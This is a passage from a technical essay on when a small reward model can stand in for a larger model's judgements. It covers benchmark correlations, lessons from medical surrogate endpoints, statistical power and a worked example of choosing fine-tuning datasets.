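Most of these studies measure quality with benchmarks or another reward model, but *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, used human votes. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models each selected preferred and rejected responses from them. The researchers used DPO to train one copy of the Llama model on each reward model's selections. They then put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models and vote, and collected 12,190 votes.

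A reward model's accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor of how well the models trained with it performed. On the hard prompts, the published accuracies correlate at about 0.7 with the final Arena scores, but with only nine models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.9. Accuracy on a reward model's weakest category of prompts was a better predictor than its average accuracy, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that the model being trained can exploit a weakness in any one category. The same could be true of a proxy, so evaluations should report its accuracy on its worst category separately.

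They also measured how well each reward model ranked 20 language models by overall quality. These rank correlations had almost no relation to the results of training. A reward model can rank two sources correctly on average and still be unreliable on individual responses. A proxy that separates two sources well could have the same weakness.

The choice of reward model made a fairly small difference to the student's Arena score, which ranged from 1172 to 1216 after training, compared with 1178 before. Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement, including Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by far the largest.

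### When benchmark accuracy points the wrong way

Shang and colleagues got much worse results from RewardBench 2. They trained four students of 1 to 3 billion parameters on UltraFeedback prompts, three times with each of 13 reward models, and measured the gain in true reward, again judged by ArmoRM. They then tested how well each kind of accuracy predicted the best reward model. Regret here is the percentage of the best available gain that a builder would lose by choosing the most accurate reward model.

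The table covers three of the students. The rank correlations and regrets are calculated from the published gains and accuracies.

| Student | Training prompts: correlation | Regret | Harm-aware: correlation | Regret | RewardBench 2: correlation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1 | 26% | 0.3 | 0% | −0.2 | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.1 | 18% | 0.4 | 0% | −0.4 | 24% |
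| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.2 | 16% | −0.2 | 22% | −0.9 | 25% |

Accuracy on the training prompts was a poor guide to downstream quality, but accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a worse one for every student. The "harm-aware" measure is accuracy on the training prompts, except that it ignores mistakes where the reward model scores a worse response above a better one but still below the student's average score. Training won't make those worse responses more likely. Selecting by this measure found the best reward model for both Llama students but worked badly for OLMo.

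The results for internlm2-1_8b-reward show why no single accuracy figure could have predicted how much each student would improve. This reward model was right on 82.8% of the training-prompt comparisons, whichever student it trained. Of the 13 reward models, it produced the largest gain for OLMo (0.281) and the smallest for the larger Llama student (0.220). It made the smaller Llama student much worse, with a change of −1.945.

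#### Why some errors help

Part of the explanation is how policy-gradient training moves probability. In the simplest setting that Shang and colleagues analyse, the student has one adjustable number, called a logit, for each response, and each response's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit. Training changes a response's logit at a rate equal to the response's current probability times the difference between its reward and the student's average reward. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.8, so the mediocre response's logit grows at a rate of 0.16, about nine times the best response's rate of 0.018, and the student can get stuck on the mediocre response for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre response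 −1 would speed up training.

If the same holds for a proxy, making its scores more accurate won't always help a student reach the best response faster. An accurate score for a fairly typical response could slow the student down. This could be used to excuse a bad reward model, but a builder can't tell in advance which errors will help without knowing the true reward.

#### Where the studies conflict

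The 0.87 correlation for best-of-16 selection and the negative correlations for training measure different things. Selection depends only on the order of the scores, while policy-gradient training also depends on their spread and on what the student writes. The 113 reward models also varied very widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. The 13 in the later study were all usable, as were the nine Tülu reward models for which the benchmark had no predictive value.

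Shang and colleagues also relabelled the RewardBench 2 responses with ArmoRM and left out one subject area, so their result isn't a direct test of the official scores. They found similar trends when a GPT model judged the students or a different reward model supplied the true reward, but their RewardBench 2 comparison still relies on ArmoRM.

Accuracy predicted the results of the human-vote study, which seems to contradict the other two training studies. The difference is probably due to its use of DPO. Each reward model selected responses once from a fixed set, and its scores were not used again. This is closer to best-of-N selection than to reinforcement learning, and reward variance does not directly affect it. Someone building a proxy to filter or select text can therefore trust accuracy more than someone who plans to use the score as a reward, but both need to measure accuracy on their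 own prompts.

### Does text closer to the distribution make a better product?

Even a perfect estimate of a larger model's output distribution is useful only if closeness to that distribution is beneficial. Much of the evidence that closeness helps comes from fine-tuning, where it usually means closeness to the model about to be trained. A proxy for a larger teacher measures closeness to the teacher instead.

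In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024), Yang, Pang and colleagues had a Llama 2 chat model rewrite the responses in a task dataset in its own words, then trained it on the rewrites. It did at least as well as a model trained on the original responses and lost less of its general ability. In *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025), Zhang, Dai and Peng collected responses to each prompt from several language models and kept the one that the model being trained gave the highest probability. This beat training on the strongest model's responses by up to 13.8 percentage points, averaged over several benchmarks.

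Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) offer a possible reason in *RL's Razor*. At similar performance on a new task, reinforcement learning made their models forget less than fine-tuning on fixed examples did. Forgetting increased with the KL divergence between the trained and original models on that task. Training on text that already fits a model changes its distribution less, so it should cause less forgetting.

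A small proxy could help with this kind of selection if the larger model is expensive to run and is the one being fine-tuned. All the candidates answer the same prompt, so the builder can compare them directly after adding log q to each score. None of these three papers used a small reward model in place of the model's own probabilities.

When the larger model is a teacher, the same evidence can count against matching it closely. The responses most typical of a strong teacher may fit a small student poorly. Razin and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which stronger language models didn't necessarily produce better training labels for a student. Ye and colleagues' adversarial student reached its teacher's judged quality with answers a third longer, so it didn't need to match the teacher's outputs closely.

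#### When the most typical text is not the best

If a model trains on an unlimited supply of its own unselected responses, the average update is zero, because the data already follow the model's distribution. Any improvement has to come from something that closeness to that distribution doesn't measure, such as better answers or a choice among responses.

Experiments on data selection also show that the most predictable text isn't always the best to train on. In *When Less Is More* (2023), Marion, Üstün and colleagues ranked pre-training documents by perplexity under a language model. Keeping documents from the middle of the ranking worked better than keeping the most predictable ones. In *From Quantity to Quality* (2023), Li, Zhang and colleagues selected examples whose instructions gave a model little help in predicting the response. To find them, they divided the loss on the response given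 its instruction by the loss on the response alone, and kept examples where this ratio was high. Training on this small part of the dataset produced a better model than training on all of it.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the result on data that fit, because Zhang and his co-authors choose among responses to one prompt, while Li and colleagues choose among examples with different prompts. A difficult question with a familiarly worded answer could meet both criteria. Filtering a whole dataset by a proxy's score mixes the two choices, and the constant for each prompt adds further noise.

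Resemblance can also act as partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb, and gave half a point for each constraint met. When one constraint was much easier than the other, the student could learn only the easy one. When it was rewarded only for meeting both, it learned both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. For other pairs of constraints, partial credit worked well.

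A proxy's score may similarly give a student credit for copying the teacher's tone and layout even when the reasoning is wrong, and tone is usually easier to copy than reasoning. This is an analogy, not a result about proxies, but a builder can check for it by plotting style and correctness separately during training. If style improves while correctness stays flat, a lower preference loss is unlikely to help unless it comes from better detection of correct answers.

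### What a fall in the loss could mean

Different changes can lower the preference loss by the same amount. The table lists a check for each change, using an older and a newer reward model.

| Possible cause | What has changed | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A better reward model | The score follows the true log ratio more closely | Test both reward models on the same new pairs. The newer one should also do better on hard pairs and have a smaller error in the known-answer test |
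| Easier pairs | The comparison text is further from the larger model's, so the loss floor is lower | Run the older reward model on the new pairs. If its loss falls by a similar amount, the pairs explain the change |
| A shortcut | The reward model has found a cue such as length or headings | Compare the losses on pairs matched for length and format. A gain from the cue alone should disappear |
| A better scale | The gaps have a more accurate size, but the order is the same | Multiply all the older model's scores by the one constant that minimises its loss on separate pairs. If this recovers the gain, best-of-N results won't improve |
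| Repeated material | Test prompts or near-copies of test responses have entered the training data | Collect new prompts and responses, and see whether the gain remains |
| A more accurate proxy with no benefit | The estimate is better, but closeness to the larger model doesn't help this product | Select data or train students with both reward models under the same budget, then compare the products by a measure that doesn't use either score |

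## Evidence to collect before relying on the proxy

A team that relies on a proxy uses its score to make choices, such as which dataset to train on or which student to release, without having people compare the trained students. To justify this, the team needs evidence from earlier choices where it knows both which option scored higher and which turned out better.

### Agreement on items and agreement on decisions

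Suppose half the responses in a pool are formal, and 80% of the formal responses and 50% of the informal ones are correct. A score that detects only style looks useful because, in pairs of one formal and one informal response where exactly one is correct, the formal response is the correct one 80% of the time.

Rewriting every informal response in the pool in a formal tone, without changing the content, raises the average score to its maximum but leaves the share of correct responses at 65%. Correcting a third of the wrong answers, without changing the tone, raises that share to about 77% but leaves the average score unchanged. The score agrees with correctness on most individual responses, yet the average is higher after the change in tone than after the corrections.

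*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) studies this problem for companies that want to release changes to an AI product based on offline tests. It distinguishes four kinds of evidence, restated here as questions about a proxy.

| What the evidence is about | Question for a proxy | Usual test |
|---|---|---|
| Single outputs | Does the larger model's response get the higher score? | Held-out pairs |
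| Whole models | Does the average score rank models as people do? | Comparison with human preferences |
| Items within one change | Does the change affect quality only through the score? | Score and quality measured on the same items |
| Changes | When a change raises the score, does quality rise too? | A record of past changes with both effects measured |

Skipping the experiment is justified only by evidence that, across changes, the effect on the score predicts the effect on quality. Schultzberg calls this property trial-level surrogacy and proves that it is independent of how the score and quality are related within each change. Even if every change affects quality only through the score, a large rise in the score may be no help in predicting whether quality will rise. This can happen when a one-point rise in the score affects quality by a different amount in each change, and sometimes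 lowers it.

### What medicine learned about surrogates

The term "surrogate endpoint" comes from clinical trials, where it means a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about, usually because it is available sooner. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, trace the formal validation of surrogates to criteria that Prentice published in 1989. The surrogate must predict the outcome, and a treatment that affects the surrogate must also affect the outcome. The surrogate must also capture the treatment's full effect on the outcome, so that once we know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the patient received doesn't help predict the outcome.

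A simple check of the proxy is whether two changes that raise its average score by the same amount also improve the product equally. The proxy would probably fail this check if one change added headings and the other fixed errors.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is a well-known case of a misleading surrogate. It tested whether suppressing the frequent extra heartbeats that some patients have after a heart attack would prevent sudden death. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, 755 of the 1,498 patients received encainide or flecainide, and the other 743 received a placebo. The trial ended early, after an average of 10 months, because the drugs had multiplied the risk of death from arrhythmia by 3.6 and the risk of death from any cause by 2.5. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* points out that the drugs did suppress the extra heartbeats. But they also caused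 fatal arrhythmias, which a count of extra heartbeats doesn't measure.

A surrogate can also fail by predicting patients' outcomes but barely predicting the effects of treatments. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of pathological complete response in breast cancer, which means that no invasive tumour remains after drug treatment. Patients with this response had less than half the hazard of a later relapse or other event (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, the drugs' effects on this response explained only 3% of the variation in their effects on event-free survival. The corresponding figure was 85% for disease-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in one type of breast cancer.

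Buyse and colleagues give three reasons for such failures, and each probably has a counterpart for proxies. A treatment may affect the outcome directly. For example, a filter may raise the score but also remove every example on a rare topic. A hidden factor may affect both measures. On easy prompts, for instance, a small model's responses may be both correct and similar to the larger model's, which creates a correlation that won't hold if the style changes. People may also act on the surrogate. If engineers spend extra time tuning the runs that scored badly, they will partly erase the difference the score predicted.

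### Small models as predictors of large ones

The closest tests in machine learning evaluate whether a small language model can predict which training data will be best for a large one. Each dataset is a possible choice, so these studies measure whether the two models favor the same choice, which is the kind of agreement a proxy needs.

*Small-to-Large Generalization* trained a reference model with 760 million parameters, and proxies of 40 million parameters and up, on each of ten datasets. Six datasets came from single sources such as Wikipedia, and selection algorithms chose the other four. The paper then checked whether the datasets that gave a proxy a low loss on a test set also gave the reference model a low loss. The losses of a 57-million-parameter proxy, trained with 175 times less compute than the reference model, generally correlated strongly with the reference model's losses. The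 correlations were consistently high on four of the six test sets and lower on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both test question answering. The 40-million-parameter proxy, trained with 370 times less compute, predicted poorly on those two.

A proxy could be useful even if it is bad at the task. On two multiple-choice tests, some proxies did no better than random guessing, but their losses still followed the reference model's. The choice of test text matters, however, because a small model's loss on generic text correlates poorly with downstream performance, according to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026).

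The researchers also used proxies of 125 million parameters and up to select training data for the reference model. Every proxy's selection beat random selection, but the benefit began to shrink once the proxy's training compute fell to about a quarter of the reference model's. A high correlation across a 175-fold gap therefore doesn't mean that decisions made across that gap are as good as they could be.

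*Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) addresses reasoning, where small models' accuracy is especially uninformative. As a 1-billion-parameter model was trained on more text, its accuracy on one set of mathematics problems gradually fell, while larger models improved. The paper's method, rBridge, measures how well the small model predicts a written solution from a leading model. It weights each token's loss by the leading model's confidence in that token, so arbitrary formatting counts less.

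| What varied | Proxy | Target | Result with rBridge | Result with the proxy's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training dataset (25) | Under 100M | 1.2B | 80.8% of pairs in the right order | About 50% at the smallest scale |
| Amount of training text | 1B | 13B | Average R² 0.874 | Average R² 0.304 |
| Amount of training text | 1B | 32B | Average R² 0.826 | Average R² 0.312 |

The first row is the best evidence about decisions. It uses the models and the measure from *DataDecide* (2025), a project that tests how well small experiments predict which training data is best. The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, of which the method put about 58 in the wrong order. In the other two rows, the points are stages of training on a single dataset. Both models usually improve as they train on more text, so a high R² there doesn't show that the proxy can be used to choose between datasets.

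The fit was weakest on HumanEval, a coding test, with an R² of 0.652. Koh and colleagues also fitted a curve on one dataset and used it to predict a 7-billion-parameter model's results after training on another. The errors were under 1.5 percentage points on four benchmarks, but on the fifth, which tests common sense, the prediction was 54.3% and the model scored 44.6%. The method ordered the two datasets correctly on all five benchmarks, but this is only one pair of datasets.

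Neither study used a reward model. The researchers trained small models on the candidate data and then measured the loss, whereas a reward model scores the data without training on it. The results therefore don't show that a reward model will work, but a builder can use the same design to test one by preparing many datasets, measuring both the proxy and the product for each, and comparing the rankings.

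Validation can also mislead if its training runs are smaller than the final one. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 datasets, tuning the large model separately for each. When small models were trained at standard learning rates, their ranking of the datasets had a correlation below 0.75 with the large model's ranking. At much lower learning rates, the correlation rose above 0.92. In many subject areas, the correlation at standard rates was near zero or negative. In one case, a slight increase in the learning rate reversed the order of two versions of the same dataset. The study took more than 20,000 training runs, which is more than most builders of a proxy could run.

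### How many pairs and how many runs

A few hundred independent pairs are enough to estimate pairwise accuracy to within a few percentage points. A share p measured on n independent pairs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For 80% accuracy on 400 pairs, this is √(0.16/400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 76% to 84%.

Each data point about decisions requires a training run. Suppose a team trains a model on each of six datasets and compares the proxy's ranking of the datasets with their ranking by the quality of the trained models. The rank correlation is 1 − 6D/(n(n² − 1)), where D is the sum of the squared differences in rank, and for six runs this is 1 − D/35. Six datasets have 720 possible orders. Only 12 of them have a D of 4 or less, and another 12 are equally close to the exact reverse, so a useless proxy would get a correlation at least this far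 from zero 3.3% of the time. Allowing a D of 6 raises this to 5.8%. To be significant at the 5% level, the correlation must therefore be at least 1 − 4/35, or about 0.89, which means the proxy's ranking can differ from the true one by at most two separate swaps of neighbours.

| Runs | Rank correlation needed for significance at 5% | Chance of reaching it if the true correlation is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
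| 6 | 0.89 | about 30% |
| 8 | 0.74 | about 60% |
| 10 | 0.65 | about 80% |
| 15 | 0.52 | about 95% |

(The last column uses a normal approximation, which is rough for six runs.)

A good proxy will usually fail with six runs and pass with ten, but the result from ten is still imprecise. An observed correlation of 0.65 from ten runs is compatible with true values from about 0 to 0.9. *Surrogate threshold effect based on a meta-analysis for the predictive value* explains that IQWiG, Germany's institute for evaluating medical treatments, sets a much higher standard, requiring the lower confidence limit of the correlation to be above 0.85. Even an observed correlation of 0.95 would need 15 trials to meet that. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* describes the institute's cut-offs as arbitrary. A builder's own cut-off will be arbitrary too, which is a good reason to write it down before seeing the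 results.

Noise lowers the correlation further. Training on the same data with different random seeds produces different models, and testing on a limited number of prompts adds error. Schultzberg shows that the observed R² is the true R² multiplied by the reliability of each measure. Reliability is the share of a measure's variance that isn't noise. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, a true R² of 0.6 appears as 0.24. The correlation therefore drops from 0.77 to 0.49, which would not be statistically significant with ten runs. Averaging three seeds raises a reliability of 0.5 to 0.75 if the noise comes only from the seeds.

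Mixing very different options has the opposite effect. Suppose three of the six datasets are raw web text and three are edited answers, and the edited ones are all better. A proxy that scores edited text above raw text but ranks at random within each group has an average correlation of 0.77 with quality, and it reaches the 0.89 threshold a quarter of the time. In Schultzberg's example, two groups of changes show no relationship within either group but have an R² of 0.81 when pooled. The test datasets should therefore differ in the same ways as the options the team will later choose between.

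If the score rises in a single run but quality shows no significant change, that proves little for or against the proxy. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* simulates cancer screening trials in which the surrogate is valid. The trials had an average power of 76% to detect an effect on the surrogate but only 37% to detect one on deaths, so many of them would find an effect on the surrogate alone.

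### Evidence for each use

The more a use depends on the score, the more evidence it needs. The table suggests a minimum for each one.

| Use | Tests | Pass mark to fix beforehand | Expensive runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering data | Train the same model on ten datasets that differ as the real options will, and rank them by score, by length and by final quality | Rank correlation of at least 0.65, a small enough loss from following the score, and better results than length on both | 10, or 30 with three seeds each |
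| Ranking candidates | On new prompts, compare the top-scoring response with a random one and with the longest one | Judges prefer the top-scoring response significantly more than half the time in both comparisons | No training, but human judgements on about 780 prompts |
| Rewarding training | The known-answer test, reward variance on the student's own responses, and an independent measure of quality at regular checkpoints | Every run with the proxy ends above every run with the cheaper method, and quality doesn't fall before the planned stopping point | 6 for one set-up, 10 or more to choose among set-ups |

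For filtering, top-k decision regret (Wang and colleagues' term) measures the loss from following the score. A team trains on the k datasets with the highest scores, keeps the best result, and measures how far it falls short of the result from the best dataset overall. This is often more useful than a correlation, because misranking the worst datasets doesn't affect the regret. All the datasets should cover the same prompts, since the constant for each prompt would otherwise distort their average scores.

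The figure of 780 prompts for ranking candidates assumes that judges prefer the top-scoring response 55% of the time. A test of that size has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference from 50%. With 400 prompts, the chance is about 50%.

Training on the score needs the most evidence because the student can over-optimise it, and the independent measure must be able to detect this. The six runs are three with the proxy and three with the method that needs less compute, such as plain fine-tuning. Six results can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so if the methods were equally good, the proxy runs would take the top three places by luck one time in 20. That result would support using the proxy in that one set-up. It wouldn't show that the score can be used to choose between two training methods, because that is a decision about changes and needs a longer record.

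Even after the proxy passes, a team can leave some choices to experiments. Schultzberg proposes a rule with three outcomes: release a change if its score rises far enough, drop it if the score falls far enough, and run the experiment otherwise. The team first chooses an acceptable risk of error, then uses the record of past changes to set the two thresholds. In the paper's main example, with a true R² of 0.6 and a 10% risk, the rule releases 14% of changes, drops 6% and sends 80% to an experiment.

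If the proxy is only weakly related to the outcome, the rule always requires an experiment. Schultzberg applied it to 183 headline tests from the website Upworthy, using a language model to rate how informative each headline was. The corrected R² between the ratings and clicks was 0.023, so a headline's rating would have had to improve by 134 points on a 100-point scale for the headline to be released without a test.

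### Wider gaps and older evidence

A proxy that works for one larger model may fail for a much bigger one, so a builder should test several gaps in size. With the Qwen2.5 family, a builder could test a reward model of 0.5 billion parameters as a proxy for models of 3, 14 and 72 billion, which are about 6, 28 and 144 times its size. If the error in the estimated ratios grows steadily with the gap, the builder has no reason to assume that it will stop growing at the next one. Koh and colleagues expect their method to work across much wider gaps than they tested. A closed model's size is usually unknown, so the builder can't tell whether the tests cover the gap.

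Evidence also goes out of date, as Buyse and colleagues describe in advanced colorectal cancer. In 10 trials from a period when few treatments were available after progression, a drug's effect on the time before the cancer progressed predicted its effect on survival with an R² of 0.98. In a later analysis of 22 trials, the R² was 0.46. More treatments had become available by then, which can weaken the link between progression and survival.

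A new version of the larger model could make the proxy less accurate, so the builder should collect 400 new pairs and compare the accuracy with the original figure. If both estimates are near 80% and each comes from 400 pairs, a fall of about 5.5 points is statistically significant. For a fall of 3 points to be significant, each estimate needs about 1,400 pairs. The builder should run the same check for new kinds of prompt, using only pairs from those prompts.

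Once the student's outputs have changed, the reward model's accuracy on the latest responses may fall either because the reward model is failing or because the student has improved, so a fall should prompt a new measurement of quality.

These checks can miss a change in the link between score and quality. Once a team stops running experiments on the options that the score rejects or approves, it no longer sees the score's mistakes. Schultzberg proposes continuing to test a random share of those decisions. If the proxy has begun to get one decision in five wrong, a random sample of 14 decisions has a 95% chance of including at least one mistake.

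### A worked case

Suppose a company fine-tunes a 7-billion-parameter model every month to answer customers' questions in the manner of a larger closed model. Each month it has ten candidate datasets, made with different open models and cleaning rules, that each contain one response to each of the same 20,000 questions. Until now the company has trained a model on each one and had people compare the results. It wants to replace some of those training runs with a 500-million-parameter reward model.

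The team writes down its pass marks first. On 400 held-out pairs, the lower end of the interval for the proxy's accuracy must be above 75%, and the proxy must beat the rule "choose the longer response". Over one month's ten runs, its rank correlation with quality must be at least 0.65. The team may use the proxy alone to choose the dataset if the proxy's first choice is within 2 points of the best. It may use the proxy to make a shortlist if the best of the proxy's top three is within 2 points. The proxy must also do better than average response length on the same measures.

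The proxy is right on 320 pairs and the length baseline on 296. Only the proxy is right on 60 pairs, and only the baseline is right on 36. The difference of 24 has a standard error of √96, or about 10, so it is statistically significant. The proxy's accuracy is 80%, with a lower confidence limit of 76%. The proxy meets both thresholds, so the team pays for the ten runs.

| Dataset | Win rate of the trained model | Rank by quality | Rank by proxy | Rank by length |
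|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 58% | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 57% | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| D | 54% | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| E | 52% | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| F | 49% | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| G | 47% | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| H | 44% | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| I | 41% | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| J | 38% | 10 | 9 | 7 |

The squared differences in rank add up to 28 for the proxy and 92 for length, which gives rank correlations of 0.83 and 0.44. Only the proxy passes, although ten runs are too few to show that its true correlation is higher than length's. The dataset the proxy ranks first, B, is 3 points below the best one, so the proxy shouldn't be used alone to choose a dataset. It can be used to make a shortlist, because its top three include A. Length can't be used even for that, because the best dataset in its top three is B.

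A shortlist of three drawn at random would include A 30% of the time, so this success is weak evidence by itself. The team therefore adopts the shortlist but audits it each month by training on the proxy's top three datasets and on one picked at random from the other seven. If the random dataset wins by more than 2 points, the team goes back to ten runs the next month.

Even if the best dataset were always among the seven, twelve monthly audits would have only an 84% chance of picking it at least once. The team therefore decides to also repeat all ten runs twice a year and whenever the larger model's version changes. If the version stays the same and no audit fails, the team does 60 training runs that year instead of 120.
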